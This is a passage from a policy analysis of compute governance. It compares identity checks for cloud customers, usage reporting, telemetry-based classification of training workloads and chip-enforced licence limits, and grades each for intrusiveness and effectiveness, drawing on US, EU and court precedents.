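A customer can get around an identity check by using false documents, a company that hides its real owner, or an honest-looking intermediary that rents compute and passes it on. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal duty on companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. The government has since eliminated most of that reporting, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. Cloud providers now have one fewer official record to check a customer's answers against.

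Checking identities only above a compute threshold also gives customers a reason to stay just below it. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people split their transactions into smaller ones, and Congress made doing so a crime. AI developers could similarly divide a project among providers. Providers could compare customer lists to spot this, though competition law may limit what rivals can share. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

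Providers may not check their customers carefully. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. A company that uses its own chips also has no provider to check it. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should cover such companies, which would in effect be verifying themselves.

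### Grades with and without a compute floor

The first column below shows the grades for the identity checks in the 2024 proposal, without its training-run requirement. The second shows the grades for Egan and Heim's full checks, applied only above a minimum threshold.

| Intrusiveness | No floor | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Low | Medium |
| Identification | High | High |
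| Uninvolved users | High | Medium |
| Continuity | Low | Medium |
| Restraint | Medium | Medium |
| Other uses | Medium | Medium |

Neither design is less restrictive in every respect. The version with a minimum threshold requires more of each customer it covers, including a stated purpose, and the provider then monitors for use that doesn't fit that purpose. A regulator could reasonably consider this version less restrictive overall, because it burdens a few large companies that can afford lawyers rather than everyone who rents a server.

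For risk reduction, the goal is keeping barred or malicious customers off rented compute.

| Risk reduction | No floor | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium | Medium for AI developers, low for hackers |
| Detection rate | Low | Medium |
| Few false alarms | Medium | High |
| Resistance to evasion | Low | Medium against companies, low against states |
| Readiness | High | High |
| Gain over existing measures | Medium | Medium |

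The detection grades are based on experience in banking, not on trials with cloud customers. They are higher with a floor because staff can investigate 50 customers properly but not 400,000. Readiness is high because banks already use these methods and chip licences now depend on them. The gain is only medium because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows something about them.

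Adding the 2024 training-run duty to the version without a floor would raise its grades for kind of information and continuity to medium. The duty would do little to keep barred customers out, because the provider would already have checked their names.

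## Reporting how much computing is used

Aggregate usage reporting shows a regulator how much computing is done on the chips a cloud provider rents out, unlike identity checks, which show the provider who is renting them. The main goals of usage reporting are to learn how much AI compute there is and to find large training runs that developers should have declared.

### What providers already record

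To bill its customers, a provider must know which customer used which chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, read providers' privacy policies and sorted the available records into layers.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance |
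| Server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

To measure how much computing is used, a regulator needs only data from the billing layer. Customers can hardly falsify this data, because the provider measures the time, in units as short as a second for servers rented on demand. Data from the cluster and server layers would make the figure more accurate, but it would also give clues about the kind of work.

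### From chip-hours to FLOP

Thresholds in law count operations, while bills count chip-hours. A simple formula connects them:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 29 days.

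The provider knows the chip-hours but has to assume the utilisation, which can determine whether the estimate crosses a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. For example, 69 million chip-hours produce 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Published estimates vary for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but assuming a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would reduce the number of chips to about 38,000. A reporting rule should therefore fix the utilisation and peak speed for each type of chip, or require providers to report only chip-hours and leave the conversion to the regulator.

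Providers could also measure use directly, with counters in the chips that record the operations performed. This removes most of the guesswork but requires closer monitoring. Even an exact count gives only an upper limit for any one training run, because the customer may have divided the chips among many jobs.

An upper limit on a customer's computing is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for detecting one. Even at 100% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 28 million H100-hours, so a customer that used 20 million cannot have carried out the whole run on those chips. A customer that used 80 million might have done so, or might have spent the time answering chatbot questions.

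### Three levels of reporting

People use "aggregate reporting" for three arrangements that expose quite different things:

- **A sector total** adds up the AI compute that all providers in a country supplied over, say, a quarter.
- **A provider total** gives the same figure for one company.
- **A customer flag** tells the regulator that a particular customer has passed a threshold.

The flag aggregates only one customer's jobs, so it amounts to a report on that customer.

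A provider's total can also expose a customer's use when the provider has only one or two large customers. Suppose a provider's smaller customers together use about 30 million chip-hours every quarter, and one quarter the provider reports 100 million. Anyone who sees the figure can infer that large customers used about 70 million, enough for a 10²⁶ run. If the industry knows that only one big AI developer rents from this provider, it can attribute that use to that developer. If there are two, each can subtract its own use to estimate the other's.

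Sector totals have the same weakness when the category is narrow. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed reporting rules for the largest models and clusters and estimated that zero to 15 companies would pass its thresholds. A published total for so few companies could reveal a good deal about each of them. An agency can reduce the risk by publishing a total only when several companies contribute and none dominates, and by rounding the figure or delaying its release.

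If the regulator adds up the providers' figures to get the sector total, it still holds every provider's total, even if it chooses not to publish them. Reporting a sector total would actually be milder if the adding were done by a statistics office that is not allowed to pass company figures to enforcement officials.

### Thresholds in American and European rules

The United States set its first federal compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster that had fast enough internal networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips running at their peak, the size of the cluster in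 the calculation above.

The Commerce Department collected some of this information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information on whether industry can support national defence. Companies would have notified the department every quarter of large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

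After the notification, the department would have sent the developer questions about its security measures, who owned and held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The developer would have had 30 days to answer. These answers would have revealed far more than a usage total. A court applying a necessity test should therefore assess the compute threshold and the questionnaire separately, since a government could need one without the other. Under the Federal Register notice, the answers would have been confidential, though the president could lift that protection in the interest of national defence.

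President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148. Ansari attributes the revocation to Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The department does not appear to have finalised the September proposal.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP remains in force. On the assumptions above, it equals about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can update the number, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for updating it automatically. The JRC, the Commission's research service, treats checking a declared figure and finding an undeclared run as separate problems. Billing records help more with checking a declared figure, because officials know which provider to ask.

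In the United States, new duties come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that they must register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These state duties do not include regular reporting of chip-hours.

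More rules may follow. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September order from California's governor asking state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by late November the state had proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, and that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum standard.

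### When routine reporting becomes a search

Lu expects usage figures to fall outside the customer's Fourth Amendment protection, but the provider can still object to handing over its own business records. Home-rental websites did so successfully in federal court in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of New York* (2019).

To find landlords who were illegally letting flats for short stays, New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar sites to report details of every short-term rental in the city each month: the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of days let and the money paid. Airbnb alone had handled more than 700,000 bookings there in 2016. A site that left out a listing could be fined $1,500 or more.

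The city argued that the data belonged mostly to the hosts. Engelmayer replied that the sites had their own reasons to keep customer records private, including competition and customers' trust, and held that forcing them to hand over the records was a search. He gave the city credit for sending no inspectors and for defining precisely what it wanted, but he called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". It covered every host, suspected of a violation or not, had no end date, and gave the sites no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The city had previously sent only 15 targeted subpoenas to the two sites that sued, which did little to show that targeted requests were impractical.

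The judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that the sites would probably win. The ruling was preliminary, and he told both sides to keep gathering evidence (Fortune, *Airbnb wins preliminary ruling blocking NYC demand for data*, 2019).

A monthly list of every cloud customer's chip-hours would closely resemble New York's demand. A sector total would not, because it contains no customer records. Customer flags fall in between. They name companies that nobody suspects, but a high threshold would limit the number to a few dozen and provide a reason for choosing those customers. A provider would still need a way to challenge the demand before it faced a penalty. Officials could also start with a provider's total and request particular records only if the total looked inconsistent with what developers had declared.

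The sites also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when companies offering remote computing to the public may give customer records to the government. Engelmayer was not persuaded, largely because New York's law required the sites to obtain hosts' consent. A state that ordered cloud providers to name large customers without their consent could face a stronger challenge under the Act. Congress could avoid that challenge by writing an exception into federal law.

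### What a usage figure leaves out

A usage figure doesn't show what the computing was for. A total of 69 million chip-hours could come from one training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten runs a tenth of that size, or the operation of a popular chatbot. The figure doesn't show danger either, partly because a developer can use very little compute to improve a model it obtained elsewhere.

A threshold on total use is almost useless for the biggest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that scale, the company would use 69 million chip-hours in less than two days, so it would pass the threshold every week whether or not it was training anything new. Flags are more informative about a mid-sized customer whose use suddenly rises.

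Cloud bills also omit chips that a developer runs for itself. To cover these chips, Heim and colleagues propose treating the developer's internal data centre as a provider and the developer as its customer. The developer would then be reporting on itself, so an auditor would need to check its figures against another source, such as electricity records or a chip registry.

### Runs spread over several providers

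Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could probably detect a training run that a developer split among them to stay below a threshold. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host such runs, that each verifies its customers, and that all of them report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The reports could identify customers by code instead of name, and whoever holds the pooled reports could add up each customer's jobs.

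The method also measures how fast a customer uses compute. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will accept a training run of at most about 18 months, because it wants to finish before its model is out of date. They would set the limit so that a run below it takes at least three years. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit is about 2,600 H100s running continuously. Disguising a training run with misleading activity will not by itself bring it under the limit, because the developer still has to perform the operations that the training needs.

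Many innocent customers would exceed this limit. The firm in the earlier example, which rents 4,000 H100s for 30 days, would exceed it and face an inspection, although its month of work comes to only 4% of 10²⁶ FLOP. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few customers to be large enough to trigger one. But the world now has enough AI compute for more than 4,000 rentals of that size, so the number of inspections could be much higher than they expect.

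They support the method by reasoning through possible cases, but have not tested it on real provider records. It would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a large model with hardly any data passing between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that new training methods could make splitting more common and large runs harder to detect. The method also needs each provider to recognise which jobs might be training, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that the defence fails if customers can hide training from their hosts. Pooling also doesn't help if the developer rents through companies that nobody has linked to it.

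The largest obstacle may be political, because providers in the United States, Europe and China would all have to share reports. Otherwise, a developer could place part of its run with a provider that does not. Customer codes would also offer limited privacy, because few companies could afford an enormous job, so its code would be easy to match to a customer.

### Grades for the three levels

These grades assume that a statistics office compiles the sector total and that flags apply only above a high threshold. A low grade for intrusiveness means that the measure is mild.

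| Intrusiveness | Sector total | Provider total | Customer flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Low | Low | Low |
| Identification | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Uninvolved users | Low | Low, or medium if one customer dominates | Medium |
| Continuity | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Restraint | Low | Low | Low |
| Other uses | Low | Medium | Medium |

The totals get low grades for uninvolved users because, although they count everyone's chip-hours, no individual record leaves the provider.

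The next table, where high is better, applies to finding undeclared training runs. The customer flag is graded without any classification of the work.

| Risk reduction | Sector total | Provider total | Customer flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Detection rate | Low | Low | Medium |
| Few false alarms | Low | Low | Low |
| Resistance to evasion | Low | Low | Low, or medium against companies if providers pool reports |
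| Readiness | High | High | High for one provider, medium if pooled |
| Gain over existing measures | Low | Low | Medium |

Most flagged customers will be running ordinary services, so flagging gets a low grade on false alarms. It may still be workable, because officials can ask a few dozen companies for an explanation.

Sector totals are much more useful for measuring how much compute there is. Billing records would give a far better count of the compute that providers rent out than public estimates of chip sales can. Flags would add names, which this goal does not require. But a national total would also have to include idle chips and companies' own data centres.

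## Telling what a workload is from its signals

A usage total cannot show whether a customer with 80 million H100-hours was training a model or serving a chatbot. If a classifier could show that 60 million of those hours went to inference, the remaining 20 million would be too few for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Workload classification therefore mainly helps with the fourth goal, finding large training runs that developers should have declared.

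### Why training leaves its own trace

During inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training a model on a given text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and roughly three times the energy.

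A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times, so its power draw stays high and fluctuates regularly, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' requests. Training also needs memory for intermediate results and planned changes to the model's weights, and its memory use typically climbs at the start and then levels off. The chips in a large run exchange results over the network at every step, in patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the work among them.

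Climate simulations, film rendering and cryptocurrency mining also keep chips busy, so high power draw alone is weak evidence that a workload is AI. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and a scientific simulation could draw the same amount.

A single reading of how a chip balances calculation and memory is not enough to identify training either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 chip and measured how many operations it performed for each unit of data moved to or from memory. In 101 configurations, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. Some language models produced almost exactly the training ratio while processing a prompt. A classifier therefore also needs to track how the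 signals change over time.

### From readings to a probability

Rahman and Tajdari built such a classifier from nine counters that Nvidia's chips already provide. The counters measure how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two internal clock speeds, and data flowing into and out of the chip. Software reads them once a second without measurably slowing the job.

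To train and test the classifier, they recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. There were 867 training runs, about half of them deliberately disguised, 352 inference runs and 185 of other kinds, including simulations, rendering and idle chips. The method has four steps:

1. Divide each run's readings into 30-second windows.
2. Calculate 166 features of each window, such as its average power draw, how fast memory use climbs and whether the readings repeat at regular intervals.
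3. Feed the features to a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each sort the window by a series of yes-or-no tests. Combining the trees' results gives a probability that the chip was training a model.
4. Flag the window if the probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more training but raises more false alarms.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows. It fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds absent from the classifier's training data.

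The tests ran on a single server with at most eight Nvidia chips, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. The tests also left out services that answer many users at once, which are a major lawful use of large clusters. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown for some of the customers a regulator would check most often.

The undisguised training runs did not include reinforcement learning either. In this method, a language model typically generates many answers and then learns from the better ones, so much of the work is inference. A classifier developed using only conventional training runs might not recognize reinforcement learning as training.

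### The earlier 95% figure and Wave

Policy papers used to cite 95% accuracy for workload classification. That figure came from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster whose operators wanted to match jobs to hardware more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues released readings from 3,430 labelled jobs, with seven measurements per chip, in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). Their best baseline method, which used a minute from the middle of each job, was 93% accurate. The first minute usually gave worse results, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network.

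Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached 95% accuracy by summarising each job from start to finish. They seem to have split the data by chip rather than by job, so chips working on the same job could appear in both the training and test data. If so, accuracy on new jobs would probably be lower.

The 95% is the classifiers' accuracy in identifying which network a job was training, from ten families of image, language and graph networks. Ansari describes it as accuracy "in identifying AI training", but every labelled job was a training job, so the result doesn't show how often a classifier would mistake running a chatbot or a climate model for training.

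*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a model is the size someone claims. A customer who pays for a large model could use it to check that the provider is not running a smaller, cheaper one. A regulator could use it to check compliance with a limit on model size. The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests on three types of GPU in which the claimed model size was 25% above or below the true size.

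Wave reads 24 detailed counters through a tool Nvidia made for finding faults in software. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it is 87–93% accurate but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. No commercial service could run under it continuously. Brief spot checks might be tolerable, since the model has to generate only two tokens (words or word fragments) in the repository's minimum-size test.

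### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose providers check 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs and the rest involve no training. If the classifier's error rates applied to whole jobs, it would flag about 99 of the training runs and 3,057 of the other jobs, so only about 3% of the flagged jobs would be training runs.

Providers can improve these odds by checking only clusters big enough for a large training run. Billing records already show which customers have them. In the table's hypothetical example, 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs use such clusters.

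| | All jobs | Large clusters, 100 undeclared runs | Large clusters, 10 undeclared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs checked | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| False alarms | 3,057 | 28 | 30 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 3% | 78% | 25% |

All three columns use the same classifier. Checking only large clusters excludes 99% of the innocent jobs and, in the middle column, none of the undeclared runs. Even in the last column, investigators would have only about 40 alarms to look into. Undeclared training on smaller clusters would go unnoticed, but that matters little if the law covers only very large runs.

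Many jobs on large clusters would be lawful, declared training, and the classifier would correctly flag those too, so a flag is useful only when compared with what the customer has declared. Heim and colleagues propose that providers verify the identity of customers who use large clusters, ask them what the cluster is for, and run a classifier to check the answer. Staff would follow up on uncertain results. The follow-up matters because a false report to a regulator can have serious consequences, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high.

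The published error rates apply to 30-second windows, and an hour-long job contains 120 of them. If errors were independent and a single flagged window raised an alarm, about 98% of non-training jobs of that length would trigger a false alarm. Under the same assumption, requiring most windows to look like training would eliminate nearly all false alarms. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a service that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. Regulators would need error rates for whole jobs on real commercial clusters before relying on either rule.

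### Training is not the same as danger

Even a perfect classifier would identify only whether a workload is training. It would flag both a hospital's model for reading scans and a model that could help design a weapon, because training either one uses the same forward and backward passes. It would miss someone using a finished model to plan a cyberattack, because that is inference.

Investigators would have to question the developer or test the model to find out whether a flagged run had produced a dangerous model. Classification suits rules that apply to every training run above a certain size much better than it suits a rule about dangerous models, where most of the companies it flagged would have done nothing the rule was meant to prevent.

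### What the signals give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the counters do not expose code, model weights or training data. That is an advantage over inspecting a customer's files. But the MIT results show that similar readings can reveal which network design a customer is training. Five of the seven measurements in the MIT data are also among Rahman and Tajdari's nine: processor use, memory activity, memory in use, temperature and power.

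The MIT classifiers could only choose from a list of known designs, so they could not have reconstructed a secret new one. In other experiments, cited in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), observers recovered a network's structure and training settings from a chip's magnetic field or memory traffic. Those signals carry much more information than nine readings taken a second apart, but a monitoring system that sampled faster or added counters to improve its accuracy could also reveal more about a customer's design.

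Records like these can also be used for purposes nobody intended when collecting them. *Leaked-Web* (2021) describes how attackers can work out which websites someone visits from a computer's internal event counters, which exist to help engineers improve performance. Those counters are in ordinary processors, not AI chips, but they too contain no text or images. Officials who held a log of a company's chips could later analyze it with new software, for example to learn when the company started a project or how often its runs failed.

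The log would also be very large. For the firm that rented 4,000 chips for 30 days, nine counters read once a second would produce about 93 billion readings. A billing record summarises the same rental as 2.88 million chip-hours. If the rule had no minimum size, providers would keep such logs on every customer, the great majority of whom never train a large model.

Milder designs could still catch long training runs. The provider could run the classifier itself, delete the readings after a short time and tell the regulator only when the result contradicted a customer's declaration. Since five seconds of readings are nearly as informative as 30, it could also sample each chip for 20 random half-minutes a month, about one part in 4,300 of the continuous log. A weeks-long training run would show up in most of the samples. This version is untested and would miss short runs. But the European Data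 Protection Supervisor's approach requires a separate justification for each part of a measure, so under it a regulator that wanted a continuous log would have to explain why samples were not enough.

### Monitoring tenants and monitoring owners

When a company rents chips, the cloud provider controls the underlying system and can read the counters itself. The company can change how its job behaves but cannot easily change what the counters record. This is the favourable case for oversight, and it covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. However, the readings depend on the provider's honesty, and they are less reliable when the company rents whole servers and installs its own operating system, because it then controls more of the software that reads the chip.

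A company that owns its chips, such as Google or Meta, controls every layer of software and could send the regulator false readings. Ansari points out that engineers designed the existing counters for finding faults, not for resisting tampering. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results would hold for owners only with three safeguards:

- The owner cannot alter the counters or the route by which the monitor reads them.
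- The chip signs each reading, so that nobody can replace it with a forged or old one.
- The regulator can confirm that the owner is running the approved classifier and not a more permissive copy.

All three depend on tamper-resistant hardware. Kimpson and colleagues report that the protected counters and monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

With a separate meter on the power supply, inspectors would not have to rely on the chip's own figures. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on one desktop computer with a plug-in meter. During ordinary work, the power drawn from the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, so an outside meter could expose crude forgeries. But Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an owner could hide, because the same energy can support very different amounts of computation. The limit becomes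 much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work and compare the results. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for timing and memory signals that remain informative in the hardest case, when the regulator can trust neither the owner's software nor the chip. Its probes still run on the owner's machines, so they are less independent of the owner than an outside meter would be.

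### Grades for tenants and owners

These intrusiveness grades, where low means mild, assume that someone keeps a continuous log unless the table says otherwise.

| Intrusiveness | Cloud tenants | Chip owners |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Medium | Medium |
| Identification | Medium | Medium |
| Uninvolved users | High, or medium if limited to large clusters | High, or medium if limited to large clusters |
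| Continuity | High, or medium with samples | High, or medium with samples |
| Restraint | Low | Low |
| Other uses | Medium if only the provider holds the readings, otherwise high | High |

Owners get the higher grade for the risk of other uses because software the regulator approved would run inside their machines, and an update could make it look for something else. Tenants face a similar risk if officials can obtain the provider's logs or choose its classifier.

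Risk reduction here means finding undeclared large training runs, and a high rating is better. The owner column describes chips as they are now, without the three safeguards.

| Risk reduction | Cloud tenants | Chip owners |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium | Low |
| Detection rate | High for undisguised runs, medium for disguised ones | Low if the owner falsifies readings |
| Few false alarms | Low for all jobs, medium for large clusters | Low for all jobs, medium for large clusters |
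| Resistance to evasion | Medium | Low |
| Readiness | Medium | Low |
| Gain over existing measures | High | Low |

Gain is graded high for tenants because current rules rely on developers to declare their own training runs, and billing records do not show whether a workload is training or inference. Readiness is only medium because the counters exist on millions of chips, but the classifier has been tested only on small machines. With all three safeguards in place, the grades for owners would be close to those for tenants, except against a government able to break into the chips.

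## Limits enforced by the chip itself

To classify work on a company's own machines, a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware. The same hardware could also support a harsher measure, a chip that stops working when its user reaches a limit. On-chip enforcement mainly serves the fifth goal, holding training to an agreed limit, because it can stop a forbidden run before it finishes.

### How a licence keeps a chip running

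Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a small circuit, called a security block, that controls an essential part of the chip, such as addition or the routing of data. The block stores a usage allowance and works in five steps:

1. When the chip powers up, the allowance is zero and the part that the block controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce. The owner sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
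3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The signed message is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is a permanent part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the controlled part stops until a new licence arrives.

The chip therefore stops unless it keeps receiving approval. A regulator could not rely on sending an "off" signal, because the owner could disconnect the chip or shield it from radio signals. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce would match an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

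At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, an H100 performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations a week. A licence for that many operations would last one week on a chip in constant use and two weeks on a chip that is idle half the time.

A chip can run at reduced capacity, instead of stopping completely, when its licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for this, and Ansari cites a proposal from the research institute RAND in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then have the computing power of 1,000. Its owner could still run small jobs but could not serve a popular chatbot, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about eight years.

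### Why a simple allowance stops too much

An allowance limits all of a chip's work, not just a particular training run. To make sure a developer with 100,000 H100s could not complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the authoriser would have to allow each chip fewer than 10²¹ operations. A busy chip would use that up in 29 days. The whole cluster would then stop, even if the developer had used it only to answer chatbot questions.

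The authoriser could renew the licences after learning what the chips had been used for, but a security block cannot provide that information, so it would have to come from the developer's own declaration or from workload classification. A simple allowance therefore either stops a lot of lawful work or depends on another oversight measure.

### Three ways to build the meter

Ansari compares three designs for counting a chip's operations and enforcing a maximum.

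| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many security blocks | An attacker must defeat most of them | No sealed boundary around them |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Can follow a single training run | One point of failure |
| Existing performance counters | Cheapest | Firmware can reach them |

Petrie estimates that each security block needs just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. To remove the chip's limits, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ansari thinks the estimate allows too few transistors for defences against attacks that read secrets from a circuit's power use or disrupt its checks with sudden voltage changes. Even blocks five times as large, however, would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors. Power-use attacks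 matter little for Petrie's main design, which stores no secret on the chip. Voltage attacks are a more serious problem, though an attacker would need them to work on thousands of separate circuits.

The second design is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks everything that enters or leaves. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

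The guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. If three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model, the receipts add up to 9 × 10²⁵. A rule could then stop that training run at 10²⁶ without affecting the developer's chatbot. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all the data through a second processor would slow the chip. The receipts also would not reveal whether a developer had trained several networks separately to use as parts of one larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large network, so they would set the limit lower to compensate.

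The third design adds a maximum to the performance counters already in chips such as the H100. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a related scheme that puts the licence check in firmware. It estimates that existing chips with common security features could support this within a year, and says the H100 appears to have those features. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for checks between states.

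### Years from use

According to Ansari, on-chip metering and hardware off-switches are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If firms had started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be ready between mid-2028 and late 2030 and widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034.

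*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for funding, predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if researchers made a concerted effort. Ansari's April 2026 survey still lists the design as needing research.

The hardware designs would mostly not apply to chips already sold. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3 times a year and every new chip carried the mechanism, today's chips would make up less than 1% of the total after four years. But today's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would still be enough for about 170 clusters of 100,000 H100s while they kept working.

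### A chip that reports instead of stopping

The same hardware can provide attestation. In the version of FlexHEG without enforcement, the guarantee processor signs a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations", and the owner passes it to the regulator. The exact figure stays on the device. A statement about location can likewise confirm only that the chip is inside a permitted area.

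Owners could also prove that they had not done a large training run. If signed receipts show that 95% of a 100,000-H100 cluster's capacity for a month was used for inference or left idle, the remaining 5% is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold.

The least-restrictive-means test applies within a single measure when a regulator chooses between attestation and blocking. The count is equally accurate and equally open to tampering in both versions, so a regulator that wants the chip to stop has to justify the stop itself.

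How much protection an automatic stop adds depends largely on how quickly the regulator could act on a report. If the chips reported every week, a 29-day run towards a limit of 10²⁶ operations would appear in the reports at about 24%, 48%, 72% and 97% of that limit. A regulator with authority over the developer would have three weeks after the first report to order it to stop. An automatic stop adds protection only if the developer might ignore the order, or if the regulator could not enforce it in time.

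Petrie and colleagues argue that attestation alone would give states no new coercive power. The device itself cannot force its owner to send anything, but a government could require attestations by law and punish owners who withheld them. Cheap, reliable attestations would make such a law easier to enforce.

They also describe a middle course, which they call a binding commitment. The owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove it early, and others can use the chip to verify that the rule is in force. The owner's consent makes this milder than an imposed limit, unless a government bars people from buying the chips without making the commitment.

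### Little disclosure, heavy restraint

A limit that a chip enforces silently is less intrusive than attestation in the kind of information it discloses, but it restricts use of the chip more, so neither measure is milder on both counts. A ranking based only on privacy would place the silent limit among the mildest measures, while one based only on freedom to use the chip would rank it as the most restrictive.

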